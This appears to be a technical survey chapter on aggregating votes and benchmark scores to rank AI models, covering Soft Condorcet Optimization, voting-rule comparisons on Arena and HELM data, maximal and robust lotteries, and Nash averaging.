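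1/(1 + e^((*a* − *b*)/*τ*)).

The penalty is ½ when the ratings are equal, close to 0 when A is far ahead and close to 1 when B is. The constant *τ* sets how gradual the change is. SCO then lowers the total penalty by *gradient descent*:

1. Give every model the same rating, in the middle of a range such as 0 to 100.
2. Draw a batch of votes, say 32, and calculate how a small rise in each rating would change their total penalty.
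3. Move every rating a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, without leaving the range.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times, then sort the models by rating.

In the five-voter example, A beats B by 5 votes, and C beats both A and B by 1 vote each. At the start, a step that uses all the votes raises A twice as fast as C because of A's large margin over B, so A leads at first, as it does under Borda. Once A is far above B, raising A further barely reduces the penalty, but raising C above A still does. Lanctot and colleagues found that SCO reached the order C, A, B under every setting they tried. When each step used all the votes, this took between 28 and 4,661 steps.

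Bradley–Terry uses the same curve to predict wins, but its penalty for a vote is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, which has no upper limit. As C moves ahead of A, the penalty for the two A votes grows faster and faster, which limits C's lead. In SCO, the penalty for a single vote never exceeds 1, and three votes for C always outweigh two for A.

The guarantee for Condorcet winners follows from the same reasoning. For each pair, the total penalty is a constant plus the pair's winner's lead in votes times the smooth penalty for placing that winner lower. A Condorcet winner leads every opponent, so raising its rating always lowers the total. It must therefore have the highest rating in the allowed range when the total is at its minimum.

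However, other models may share that top rating, and gradient descent may stop at a ranking that is not the best overall. Lanctot and colleagues also tested a different penalty, for which gradient descent reliably finds the lowest total. But this penalty puts A first in the five-voter example, as Elo does.

### How well the approximation works

Lanctot and colleagues tested SCO on PrefLib, a public archive of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. They could compute the exact Kemeny–Young ranking for 865 sets of votes with at most ten candidates. For each number of candidates, SCO's average normalised Kendall-tau distance from the exact ranking was between 0 and 0.043. The largest average was for six candidates, equivalent to about two thirds of a pair out of 15 in the wrong order. With ten candidates the average was 0.023, or about one pair out of 45.

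For larger sets, they could check only whether SCO put the Condorcet winner first when one existed. It did so in 92% to 100% of cases in every group with up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% of cases above that size. The sets with more than 500 candidates had about 2,190 on average, so neighbouring ratings in a 100-point range would be about 0.05 apart. At that distance the smooth penalty is close to ½ whichever model is ahead, which may explain the drop. Arena's leaderboards are much smaller, so this limit matters little for them.

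The test of missing data used the simulated four-player contests among 20 players of known skill. When 59% or more of the pairs had never met, SCO came closest to the true order, whether the simulation drew players at random or matched them by skill. With matched players and fewer than half of the pairs missing, the ranked pairs rule did about as well as SCO.

Missing data are common on Arena. In the log that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, only about a third of the possible pairs had at least 50 votes with a winner. But SCO's advantage over Bradley–Terry appeared mainly when players were matched by skill, so it may be small on Arena, where pairings are currently nearly random.

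SCO also did well on a far sparser set of real results, 31,049 games of the seven-player board game Diplomacy among 52,958 people. Ranked pairs would have taken too long to run. On games not used for fitting, SCO put an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each game in the wrong order, against 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. Random guessing would average 10.5. The comparison slightly favors SCO, because 8.10 was its lowest error on the test games, reached before the error began to rise.

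*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) later compared more methods, measuring how close each came to a reference order over 10,000 rounds of new results. On simulated data with eight agents and a known true order, Elo fitted to all the results had a slightly lower average error than SCO, 0.006 against 0.007 in normalised Kendall-tau distance. Copeland had 0.010 and ranked pairs 0.012. On scores from eight agents in 57 Atari video games, SCO had the lowest error, 0.008 against Elo's 0.011. The Atari agents have no known true order, so the reference was the Kemeny–Young ranking, which has the smallest total Kendall-tau distance to the results of the individual games and is the ranking SCO is designed to find.

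## What happens when voting rules re-rank real models

Voting rules can rank the same models differently in a constructed example, but real results may allow few such differences. For some tables of win rates, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young must all give the same order.

### When the rules must agree

If a tie counts as half a win and every pair of models counts equally, the three rules agree when every model that beats another also does at least as well as that model against every third model. For example, if X beats Y, and Y wins 55% of its comparisons with Z, then X must win at least 55% of its own comparisons with Z.

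For any two models where X beats Y, X's win rate against each third model is at least as high as Y's. X also has the higher win rate in their direct comparisons, so its Borda total is higher. X beats every third model that Y beats and at least ties every one that Y ties. It also gets a point for beating Y, so its Copeland score is higher too.

The result for Kemeny–Young follows from Borda's. The Borda order agrees with the majority on every pair, so no ranking can contradict fewer votes. Any ranking that reverses a majority preference would contradict more, so Kemeny–Young must also agree with every majority. The three orders can therefore differ only on tied pairs. Ranked pairs and Schulze give this order too, because there are no cycles, and so does Bradley–Terry if every pair has the same number of comparisons.

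A cycle always breaks the condition, but the rules can also disagree without one. In the five-voter example, C beats A, but A does better than C against B. The difference between two Borda totals shows how large such an effect must be:

A model's total is the sum of its win rates against every other model. The difference between X's total and Y's total therefore equals X's margin over Y plus the sum, over all third models, of X's win rate against that model minus Y's win rate against it.

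Y overtakes X when Y's combined win-rate advantage against the other models exceeds X's margin in their head-to-head comparisons. If X wins 52% of those comparisons, its margin is 0.04. On a list of 25 models, Y needs an average win rate only 0.17 percentage points higher than X's against the other 23. If X wins 70%, Y needs 1.7 points. Close contests are therefore the easiest to reverse, and sampling error also makes their winners the least certain.

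Uneven data can cause disagreement too, since a few chance votes on a rarely compared pair can break the condition.

A narrow majority need not mean that two models are nearly equal. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is better than B, and B is better than C, but voters notice some differences more easily than others. With one set of numbers, A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C. The majority favors the better model in every pair, but Bradley–Terry ranks B first.

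### Tasks as voters

In 2022, Rofin and colleagues used voting rules to combine results across tasks. A year later, Lanctot and colleagues applied the idea more widely and called it *Voting-as-Evaluation*. One of their datasets was AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight tasks, such as querying databases and shopping on websites. GPT-4 scored best on seven of the eight and came first under every rule, though it tied with Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo under approval voting.

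Further down the ranking, the rules differed slightly. Leaving out ties, Borda and Copeland put 7 of the 300 pairs of models in opposite order. ChatGLM2 ranked fifth under Borda and seventh under Copeland. AgentBench's own ranking, based on a weighted average of the task scores, differs from Borda's on 12 pairs and from Copeland's on 11. Switching from average scores to votes changed the order a little more than switching between Borda and Copeland.

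A comparison of eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games gave a similar result. No two games ranked the agents in the same order, yet Rainbow came first under every rule. Lanctot and colleagues report that only one agent, A3C, changed its position relative to the others, but the detailed STV results in their appendix also swap two other pairs. A3C came second under plurality, because it had the best score on 12 games, third under STV, and fourth or fifth under the other rules. It varied between fourth and fifth because it tied with the agent next to it, each scoring higher than the other on 27 games.

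First place was less stable on the other datasets. The table shows the winner under each rule.

| Candidates | Voters | Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze | Borda | Approval | Plurality | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench models | 8 tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 (tied) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Atari agents | 54 games | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow |
| Atari agents, a human and random play | 54 games | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow | human | human |
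| HELM models | 8 metrics | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 (tied) | text-ada-001 (tied) | text-ada-001 |
| HELM models | 39 test scenarios | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
| Prompts for summarising text | 5 tasks | prompt 6 | prompt 3 | prompt 6 | prompt 2 | prompt 2 |
| Agents in a simulated 3D world | 46 tasks | agent 119 | agent 12 | agent 20 | agent 119 | agent 119 |

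Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze always chose the same winner. In every dataset, one candidate beat or tied each of the others, so these rules had no cycle to resolve at the top. Most of the disagreement came from rules that reward first-place finishes. The human player had the highest score on 19 Atari games, more than any agent, but came seventh of ten under Copeland. In the first HELM dataset, text-ada-001 tied for first under plurality with the best result on just two of the eight metrics.

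HELM, Stanford's collection of tests for language models, has 39 scenarios. Code-davinci-002 beat each of the other models in a majority of the scenarios they shared, but it was not in the top ten under Borda. Missing results probably explain most of this difference, because not every model had a result for every scenario, and a model gets no Borda points where it has no result.

Some of these winners had very small leads. Prompt 3 won under Borda by 22 points to 21 with only five voters, so one task could have changed the result. Lanctot and colleagues give no margins of error for the winners.

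Changing the voters' weights could matter more than changing the rule. For a user who wants a safe and fair model, Lanctot and colleagues counted HELM's toxicity metric five times and its bias and fairness metrics three times each. YaLM, which had not won under any of the rules before, then came first under seven of the nine.

Copeland's ranking of human Diplomacy players predicted the results of unseen games better than Elo ratings did, while Borda's ranking predicted them worse than Elo. In a later test of Soft Condorcet Optimization on the same games, Copeland and Elo did equally well.

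Poor measurements can also make rules disagree. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) treats the metrics of a small financial-language benchmark as voters. With three metrics, Bradley–Terry, Borda and ranked pairs gave the same order. With two more metrics, Bradley–Terry differed from the other two rules on third and fourth place, although there were no cycles. The study suggests that the added metrics could not properly distinguish the models because the benchmark's answers were spread unevenly across categories.

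When the voters are a few conflicting metrics, cycles are easy to find. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. It took three metrics at a time from a list of six, which included accuracy, running time and output length, and looked for three models that formed a majority cycle. It found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. But three unrelated random rankings produce a cycle in one of every 18 sets of three models, so a search through many models and metrics will nearly always find one. The result therefore doesn't show that cycles are common enough to disturb a ranking.

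### Models that rank one another

Models can also be voters, as tasks and metrics can. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions. Each model ranked all six responses, including its own, without seeing which model had written them. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question and measured how well the result agreed with Arena's ranking of the models. The table shows average correlations on a set of general questions written by GPT-4.

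| Method | Kendall's correlation | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny–Young | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Dodgson | 0.370 | 0.313 |
| Borda | 0.348 | 0.302 |
| Copeland | 0.322 | 0.342 |
| Best single model as judge | 0.291 | 0.313 |
| STV, one winner | −0.237 | −0.151 |

(Dodgson's rule ranks each model by how few swaps of neighbours on the ballots would make it a Condorcet winner.)

The study names Kemeny–Young as the best method overall, but its lead is small, and Dodgson's rule does slightly better on Kendall's correlation. The correlations vary widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The reported averages suggest a set of about 50 questions, which would give each average a standard error of about 0.05, larger than most of the differences between the leading rules. The negative result for STV is odd, because the same ballots gave positive correlations under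 every other rule. The software may have listed the STV results in reverse order.

The researchers also produced a peer ranking for each benchmark and compared it with a ranking by accuracy. Because six models form only 15 pairs, the Kendall correlations with Arena can be read as counts of reversed pairs. The peer ranking reversed 1 pair on GSM8K (school mathematics), 1 on creative writing, 2 on MMLU, 2 on GPQA (science) and 4 on C-Eval (Chinese). The accuracy ranking agreed with Arena less well than the peer ranking did on every benchmark with correct answers except MMLU, where the accuracy ranking's correlation was 0.894 and the peer ranking's was 0.733.

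This comparison does not isolate the effect of Kemeny–Young. The peer rankings are based on models' opinions of whole responses, while accuracy measures only whether an answer is right. The researchers also used Kemeny–Young within each question but then averaged the resulting ranks across questions. Averaging ranks is Borda's rule, so each benchmark's final ranking comes from both rules.

Combining the votes limited self-preference. Leaving out each model's ranking of itself changed the average ranks on the general questions by at most 0.31 places. Without aggregation, the gap between a model's ranking of itself and its peers' ranking of it reached 0.90 places. Any method that gives six judges equal weight would reduce one judge's influence, so this too is only weak evidence for a particular rule.

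### Arena's votes under other rules

Few studies seem to have applied voting rules directly to Arena's votes to re-rank the models. The clearest example is in an appendix by Lanctot and colleagues, who applied rules that need only pairwise results to 33,000 early Arena conversations covering 20 models.

Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze gave the same order for all 20 models, except that Copeland left two models tied for 16th place. GPT-4 came first, followed by two versions of Claude, Guanaco-33b and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each of these five beat every model below it, so no cycle could affect the top five places. Lanctot and colleagues describe the results as mostly consistent with Arena's Elo ratings but do not count the differences. They did not try Borda or Kemeny–Young. The three rules all follow the majorities when there are no cycles, so comparing them with Borda would have been a stronger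 test.

Three lower-ranked models did form a cycle. GPT4All-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM-6b by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2. A single changed vote could have turned either of the two-vote wins into a tie, so this cycle may well be due to chance.

Daynauth and colleagues re-ranked a larger sample of Arena's votes by raw win rate, which gives Borda's order if every pair has the same number of votes. The rank correlation with Bradley–Terry was 0.91 for Arena's 57 models and 0.98 for the more evenly sampled SLAM data. Uneven sampling probably explains part of the difference.

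*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports the win rates of eight image generators, labelled A to H, from votes on Arena. Applying Borda and Copeland to these win rates gives the following results.

| Model | Average win rate | Borda place | Copeland points | Copeland place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.1% | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 53.7% | 2 | 4.5 | 3 (tied) |
| D | 53.0% | 3 | 4.5 | 3 (tied) |
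| C | 52.9% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 52.6% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 43.4% | 6 | 1.5 | 6 (tied) |
| G | 42.4% | 7 | 1.5 | 6 (tied) |
| H | 35.9% | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Model A wins at least 60% of its comparisons with every other model, so it comes first under any of these rules. The Borda and Copeland orders differ only in the position of C relative to B and D. C is fourth under Borda and second under Copeland, which reverses 2 of the 28 pairs. B, C and D form a cycle in which B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52% and C beats B with 51%. Kemeny–Young ranks B above C despite the 51% majority for C, and gives the same order as Borda apart from a tie between F and G.

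Sampling error could easily explain C's move. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 votes on one pair, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,400. Hays and colleagues say a pair on Arena typically has tens to hundreds. The published win rates are also rounded to whole percentages, and the unrounded rates could put C and D in a different Borda order.

### How often the conditions fail

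The same study checked seven datasets for the properties that would make rules agree. Five came from Arena, covering text, images, vision and search, and two from another platform for comparing image and video generators. All seven had a Condorcet winner. In four of them, at least one set of three models had no consistent majority order. One of the four was the early Arena log that Lanctot and colleagues had used, and the study lists the same three weak models as its example.

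Strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry requires, failed in all seven datasets. The condition for agreement between Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young is at least as strict, so it failed too. In six datasets, at least one model beat another without having a higher Borda total. Among five text models, for example, DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 in direct votes but did not have a higher Borda total. The five had no cycles, so Copeland and Kemeny–Young rank R1 above V3, while Borda does not.

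These failures are less serious than they sound. The study treats the observed win rates as exact, so a condition that must hold for every set of three models will often fail by chance alone. Some of its datasets are also small selections from a longer leaderboard.

Xing tested Arena's votes against sampling error. The test measures how much of the variation in the log-odds between models is inconsistent, meaning that no single set of scores can reproduce it.

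Xing started with 57,477 comparisons. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The inconsistent share was 4.2%. To find out how much of this could be noise, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes with the same number on each pair. The inconsistent share averaged 2.5% across these sets and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. The result remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, and the estimated excess was largest for coding prompts.

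The departure from Bradley–Terry is probably real but small. After a correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. Xing does not re-rank the models, but a departure this small may leave the order unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues found a clear departure among related models, but correcting for it barely changed the order.

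The cause is uncertain. Xing theorizes that voters notice some differences between responses more easily than others, but pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern. Arena's choice of which pairs to compare may also affect the result.

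## Maximal lotteries: a set of winners instead of a ranking

Every ranking of the models in the cycle example contradicts a majority. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by giving each model a probability instead of a rank. A model drawn with those probabilities does not lose on average to any opponent. Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984.

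### The margin matrix as a game

In a two-player game, each player picks a model without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives their model's margin over the second player's model, and the second player loses the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and payoffs. In the cycle example, a player who picks A gains 0.2 against B and loses 0.6 against C.

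Always picking the same model is risky here, as it is in rock-paper-scissors, because each model loses to another. A player can instead pick at random. If *pᵢ* is the probability of picking model *i*, and *Mᵢⱼ* is its margin over model *j*, the average margin over *j* is

Σᵢ *pᵢMᵢⱼ*.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that makes this average at least zero for every *j*. An opponent who also picks at random cannot do better, since the result is then an average of values that are all at least zero. No lottery can guarantee a positive margin, because the opponent could use the same lottery and break even. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a maximal lottery always exists.

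*Linear programming*, a standard way to maximise a quantity under linear constraints, can find the lottery. The computer looks for the probabilities that make a guarantee *t* as large as possible. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the lottery's average margin over each model must be at least *t*. With 129 models, there are 129 probabilities and 129 margin constraints, which is a small problem for a computer.

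The cycle example is small enough to solve by hand. If the lottery breaks even against each model, then

- against A, 0.6*p*(C) = 0.2*p*(B);
- against B, 0.2*p*(A) = 0.4*p*(C);
- against C, 0.4*p*(B) = 0.6*p*(A).

B is therefore three times as likely as C, and A is twice as likely as C, so the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. The table shows how much each model contributes to the lottery's average margin over each opponent.

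| Opponent | From A | From B | From C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| B | +0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| C | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the highest probability because C beats A by the largest margin. A has the lowest average win rate of the three but twice C's probability, so the probabilities do not measure average performance.

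In the five-voter example, C is the Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 1, because any lottery that sometimes picks A or B would lose to C on average. A maximal lottery therefore does not give each group of voters a proportional share of the probability. A rule that draws one voter at random and picks that voter's favourite would pick A 40% of the time.

### Consistency without a contradiction

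In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that only maximal lotteries combine two kinds of consistency, given a few technical conditions such as continuity. The first is that if two groups of voters have the same maximal lottery, the combined group has it too, because each combined margin is a weighted average of the two groups' margins.

Young and Levenglick proved that no deterministic rule can always elect a Condorcet winner and also guarantee that when two groups of voters get the same result separately, they get it when combined. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict. For the two groups in the proof, the maximal lottery gives each model a 1/3 chance in the first group and always picks B in the second. Because the two lotteries differ, the guarantee does not apply, and A, the Condorcet winner of the combined vote, can win it.

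The other kind of consistency concerns clones. Copies of a model share its probability, and all other models keep theirs. Adding two copies of A to the cycle example moved B from first place to last under Kemeny–Young, but under a maximal lottery B keeps its 1/2. If one of the copies loses to A but matches A's results against the other models, that copy gets zero probability and A keeps its 1/3.

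Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy of a model can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose B beats A in 51% of comparisons, so B has a probability of 1. Now add D, a near-copy of A that beats B 51% of the time and loses to A 51% of the time. The three models form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability falls to 1/3. The same would happen if each 51% were 50.1%. Two versions of a real language model are near-copies at best, so the protection against exact clones may not help much when contests are close.

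Adding a model can also help one that was losing. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer A to B, so B's probability is zero. Adding a third model that beats A and loses to B creates a cycle and raises B's probability to 1/3, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

A maximal lottery usually gives only a few models a positive probability, and often only one. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 candidates in which fewer than four had a positive probability on average. All seven datasets in the earlier study of win rates from Arena and another platform had a Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery would pick only that model in each. Copeland and ranked pairs would also rank it first.

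### Repeating the lottery to produce tiers

A lottery separates the winners from the rest but does not order the rest. Lanctot and colleagues therefore put every model with a positive probability in the top tier, remove those models, and compute a new maximal lottery for the others, repeating this until no models remain. A model's score is the number of tiers below it plus its probability. In the five-voter example, C scores 3, A scores 2 and B scores 1. In the cycle example, all three models share one tier, and B scores 0.50, A scores 0.33 and C scores 0.17.

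On AgentBench, this produced 17 tiers for 25 models, and each of the top six models had a tier to itself. The 20 models in the early Arena data also formed 17 tiers. One tier contained the three weak models that form a cycle: GPT4All-13b-snoozy, with a probability of 0.83, and RWKV and ChatGLM, with 0.08 each. GPT4All's probability is high because RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20 votes, ten times the margin in each of the other two contests.

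Ties make some tiers arbitrary. Two models can form a two-model tier only if they tie exactly, because otherwise the one preferred over the other would beat any lottery that mixes them. In the Arena data, WizardLM-13b tied with Koala-13b and beat every other model remaining at that stage. A lottery that always picked WizardLM would have been equally valid, but the software gave Koala a probability of 0.003. That put Koala seventh, ahead of PaLM 2 and two versions of Vicuna, all of which beat it, while Copeland ranked it tenth.

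The Atari results show the same problem, because A3C tied with Dueling DQN. With eight agents, A3C had a probability of 0.98 and Dueling DQN had 0.02. After Lanctot and colleagues added a human player and random play, A3C had 0.17 and Dueling DQN had 0.83, although their results against each other had not changed. Anyone publishing such tiers would need a fixed rule for choosing among equally valid lotteries.

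### Why a small change in the voters can move the lottery

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, argue that the lottery is too sensitive to who votes. In their example, both English and Spanish speakers prefer model X to Y, and Y to Z, 80% of the time. But English speakers prefer X to Z 80% of the time, and Spanish speakers prefer Z to X 80% of the time. The maximal lottery for the combined votes depends on the share of English speakers:

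| English speakers | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 39% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At 51%, X beats Z and is the Condorcet winner. At 49%, Z beats X, which creates a cycle and moves half of the probability to Z. This two-point change in the voters has a larger effect than the next ten points. The lottery's probabilities can also change while every majority stays the same, because in a cycle they depend on the ratios between margins. If the margins are all close to zero, a small change in the votes can alter those ratios a lot.

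The 51% lottery also serves Spanish speakers badly. Among them, X wins only 20% of its comparisons with Z, which isn't visible in the combined votes.

### Planning for the worst mix of groups

The *robust lottery* that Khalaf and colleagues propose keeps the groups separate. Each group has its own margin matrix and a weight, which is initially its share of the votes. For any lottery, they find its average margin under the least favourable combination of weights and opponent:

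min over *w* and *j* of Σₖ *wₖ* × (the lottery's average margin over model *j* in group *k*),

where *wₖ* is the weight of group *k*. The robust lottery is the one for which this worst result is best.

The radius *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the total weight that can move from some groups to others. If English has 71% of the votes and Chinese 7%, a radius of 0.05 allows English to fall to 66% while Chinese rises to 12%. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery. A radius of 1 allows any mix, and the worst mix is then always a single group, because an average over groups cannot be lower than the result in the worst group.

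For small radii, the effect has a simple form. As long as *ρ* is no larger than the smallest group's weight, the lottery's worst margin over an opponent is

its average margin − *ρ* × (its margin in the best group − its margin in the worst group).

The robust lottery therefore gives up some average performance to reduce differences between groups.

Linear programming still works. With a radius of 1, the computer maximises *t* as before, but the lottery's average margin must be at least *t* against every model in every group. For smaller radii, finding the worst weights is a linear program inside the main one. Duality, a standard technique, replaces this inner program with extra variables and constraints, whose number grows with the number of models times the number of groups. Evaluators can add other linear constraints, such as a maximum average price.

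With a radius of 1, the robust lottery in the example picks X two thirds of the time and Y one third of the time. It wins at least 40% of comparisons with any model in either language, compared with 20% for X alone. The lottery includes Y but not Z, although most people in both groups prefer X to Y. Y beats Z in both languages, so including it reduces the lottery's losses to Z among Spanish speakers. A robust lottery can thus include a model even when most people in every group prefer another model in the lottery.

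Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding weaker versions of a model does not change the other models' weights. However, robust lotteries do not keep the guarantee for merged groups, because merging can change which mix is worst.

They also derive a radius that protects against sampling error in the group weights:

*ρ* = √(*K*/*n*) + √((2/*n*) ln(2/*δ*)),

where *K* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of votes and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. For four groups, 37,109 votes and a 5% chance of failure, this is only about 0.025. A much larger radius is a decision to protect smaller groups, not a precaution against sampling error in the weights. The formula also assumes that the win rates within each group are known exactly, which is far from true for small groups.

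### Results on Arena and HUMAINE

The main test used Arena votes from April to July 2025. Khalaf and colleagues kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a radius of 1, the robust lottery spread over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The robust lottery's win rate in its worst language was substantially higher than the ordinary lottery's, even when both had to stay within the same price limit.

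To test the lotteries on new votes, the researchers fitted them to 80% of the data and evaluated them on the rest, repeating this on 200 resampled datasets. As the radius grew, the win rate rose for the worst-served language and fell modestly for the best-served languages. The gap between win rates on the fitting data and the held-out data shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2. The ordinary lottery often puts all its probability on the model that looks best in one sample, so spreading the probability makes its performance more predictable. In the resampled data, OpenAI's o3 also gained probability as the radius grew. It was not among the four models above, so which models are in the winning set seems to depend partly on the sample.

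The study also measured how often language groups disagree about which of two models is better. For the five most disputed pairs, the rate of these *preference reversals* was 42% to 47%. For example, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Gemini.

These rates depend on how many votes come from the languages on each side of a disagreement, not on how strongly the two sides disagree. They match the chance that two votes on a pair, drawn at random, come from languages on opposite sides. For Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one side had 54 votes and the other had 32, which gives 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 47%. With two opposing sides, the rate cannot exceed 50%.

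The evidence of disagreement is also weak. In the five reported pairs, each non-English language had between 5 and 30 votes. In four of these pairs, the model that won in English lost in the other three languages. If two models were equally good in every language, this would happen about one time in eight, ignoring ties. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a search for the most disputed ones could find several like this by chance.

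The small size of some groups also affects the test of the lotteries. A fifth of the Chinese votes is about 500, or two per pair of models. The higher win rate for the worst-served group is plausible, since the method is designed to raise it directly, but there are too few votes to determine precisely which models serve Chinese speakers best.

HUMAINE, a dataset from the research company Prolific, records who cast each vote. Khalaf and colleagues used 15 of its models and the four largest ethnic groups, which each had between 1,392 and 14,266 votes. Again, a larger radius raised the held-out win rate for the worst-served group and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones. A larger radius also narrowed the gap between fitting and held-out win rates, both on HUMAINE and on Arena's search data.

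### What a lottery leaves open

A maximal lottery doesn't help someone choose between the tenth and twelfth models if both have a probability of zero. It also gives a narrow Condorcet winner all the probability, even if the runner-up is almost as good. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not produce a ranking and point to the tiers as an alternative. Haghtalab and colleagues instead try to represent groups within a ranking, so that users can find a model they like near the top.

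Brandl and colleagues suggest that a lottery's probabilities can be read as shares of time or money, and that random draws are more acceptable when a decision recurs often. A company could therefore use a lottery to divide its requests among several models. But if it knows the language of each request, it can usually do better by choosing a model for that language. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) similarly learns a separate maximal lottery for each context. A robust lottery makes more sense when the groups are known during evaluation but unknown when the model is used.

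Someone must also choose the groups. Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes by language because the data contained no other information about the voters. This division protects Polish speakers as a group, but not beginners, programmers, or English speakers with minority tastes. With HUMAINE, they also tried political groups, the four largest of which were Democrat, Labour, Republican and Independent. These labels mix American and British politics, so a difference between groups could reflect nationality as much as political views.

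Smaller groups would reveal more differences but leave fewer votes in each. With a radius of 1, a group with 7% of the votes can determine the result as easily as one with 71%, even though its win rates are much less certain. The choice of groups and radius therefore determines how much each group's preferences count, as the choice of weights does in an average.

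## Ratings from a game between models and prompts

A maximal lottery gives copies of a language model no extra weight, but it offers no protection against copies of a prompt. It is calculated from the margin matrix, which averages over prompts, so anyone who submits one prompt a hundred times changes the margins and may change the winner. Some game-theoretic ratings address this by adding a player who chooses the prompts.

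### Why repeated prompts change an average

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three AI systems and three tasks, then adds task 3b, a minor variant of task 3.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Task 3b | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| **B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
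| **C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

The extra task reverses the order from A, B, C to C, B, A, although it measures almost nothing new. Bradley–Terry has the same weakness, because each copy of a prompt adds wins for the models that do well on it.

Voting rules can fail in the same way. Tasks 1 and 2 rank the systems A, B, C, and task 3 ranks them C, B, A, so if each task is a voter, the majority order is A, B, C. Adding two variants of task 3 would reverse every majority. Ranked pairs and Schulze would reverse their order too, because their resistance to clones covers candidates, and the added tasks are cloned voters.

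### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which weights tasks by solving a game. One player picks a system and the other picks a task. The first player gains the system's score on that task and the second loses the same amount, so the second favours hard tasks. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, which may be random. A system's rating is its average score across tasks, with each task weighted by the probability that the second player picks it at equilibrium.

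In the example, the system player picks A 61% of the time and C 39%, while the task player picks task 1 70% of the time and task 3 30%. With these weights, A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85.00. Adding task 3b changes none of the ratings. The system player's mix of A and C would average 85.27 on task 3b but 85.06 on task 3, so the task player has no reason to use the new task. An exact copy of task 3 would share its 30%.

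The ratings are stable, but they differ from the original averages. B was second on the three original tasks and is now last, and task 2, which was A's best task, now has no weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a version in which systems play one another. It resembles the two-player game behind maximal lotteries but uses log-odds instead of margins. When a game has several equilibria, they choose the one with the highest *entropy*, which spreads probability most evenly. They prove that adding exact copies of a system or task does not change the ratings at this equilibrium.

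The main weakness of Nash averaging is that it can give no weight to most of the data. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents and 54 Atari games, it put all the weight on four games, Assault (36%), Boxing (29%), Breakout (26%) and Venture (9%), and four agents tied for first. On AgentBench it used two of the eight tasks and gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 was not the best model. With these weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

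Such games typically concentrate the weight on a small number of prompts. Barring coincidences in the scores, the number of prompts with positive weight equals the number of models that tie for first. A benchmark with 25 models would therefore give weight to at most 25 prompts, even if it had thousands.

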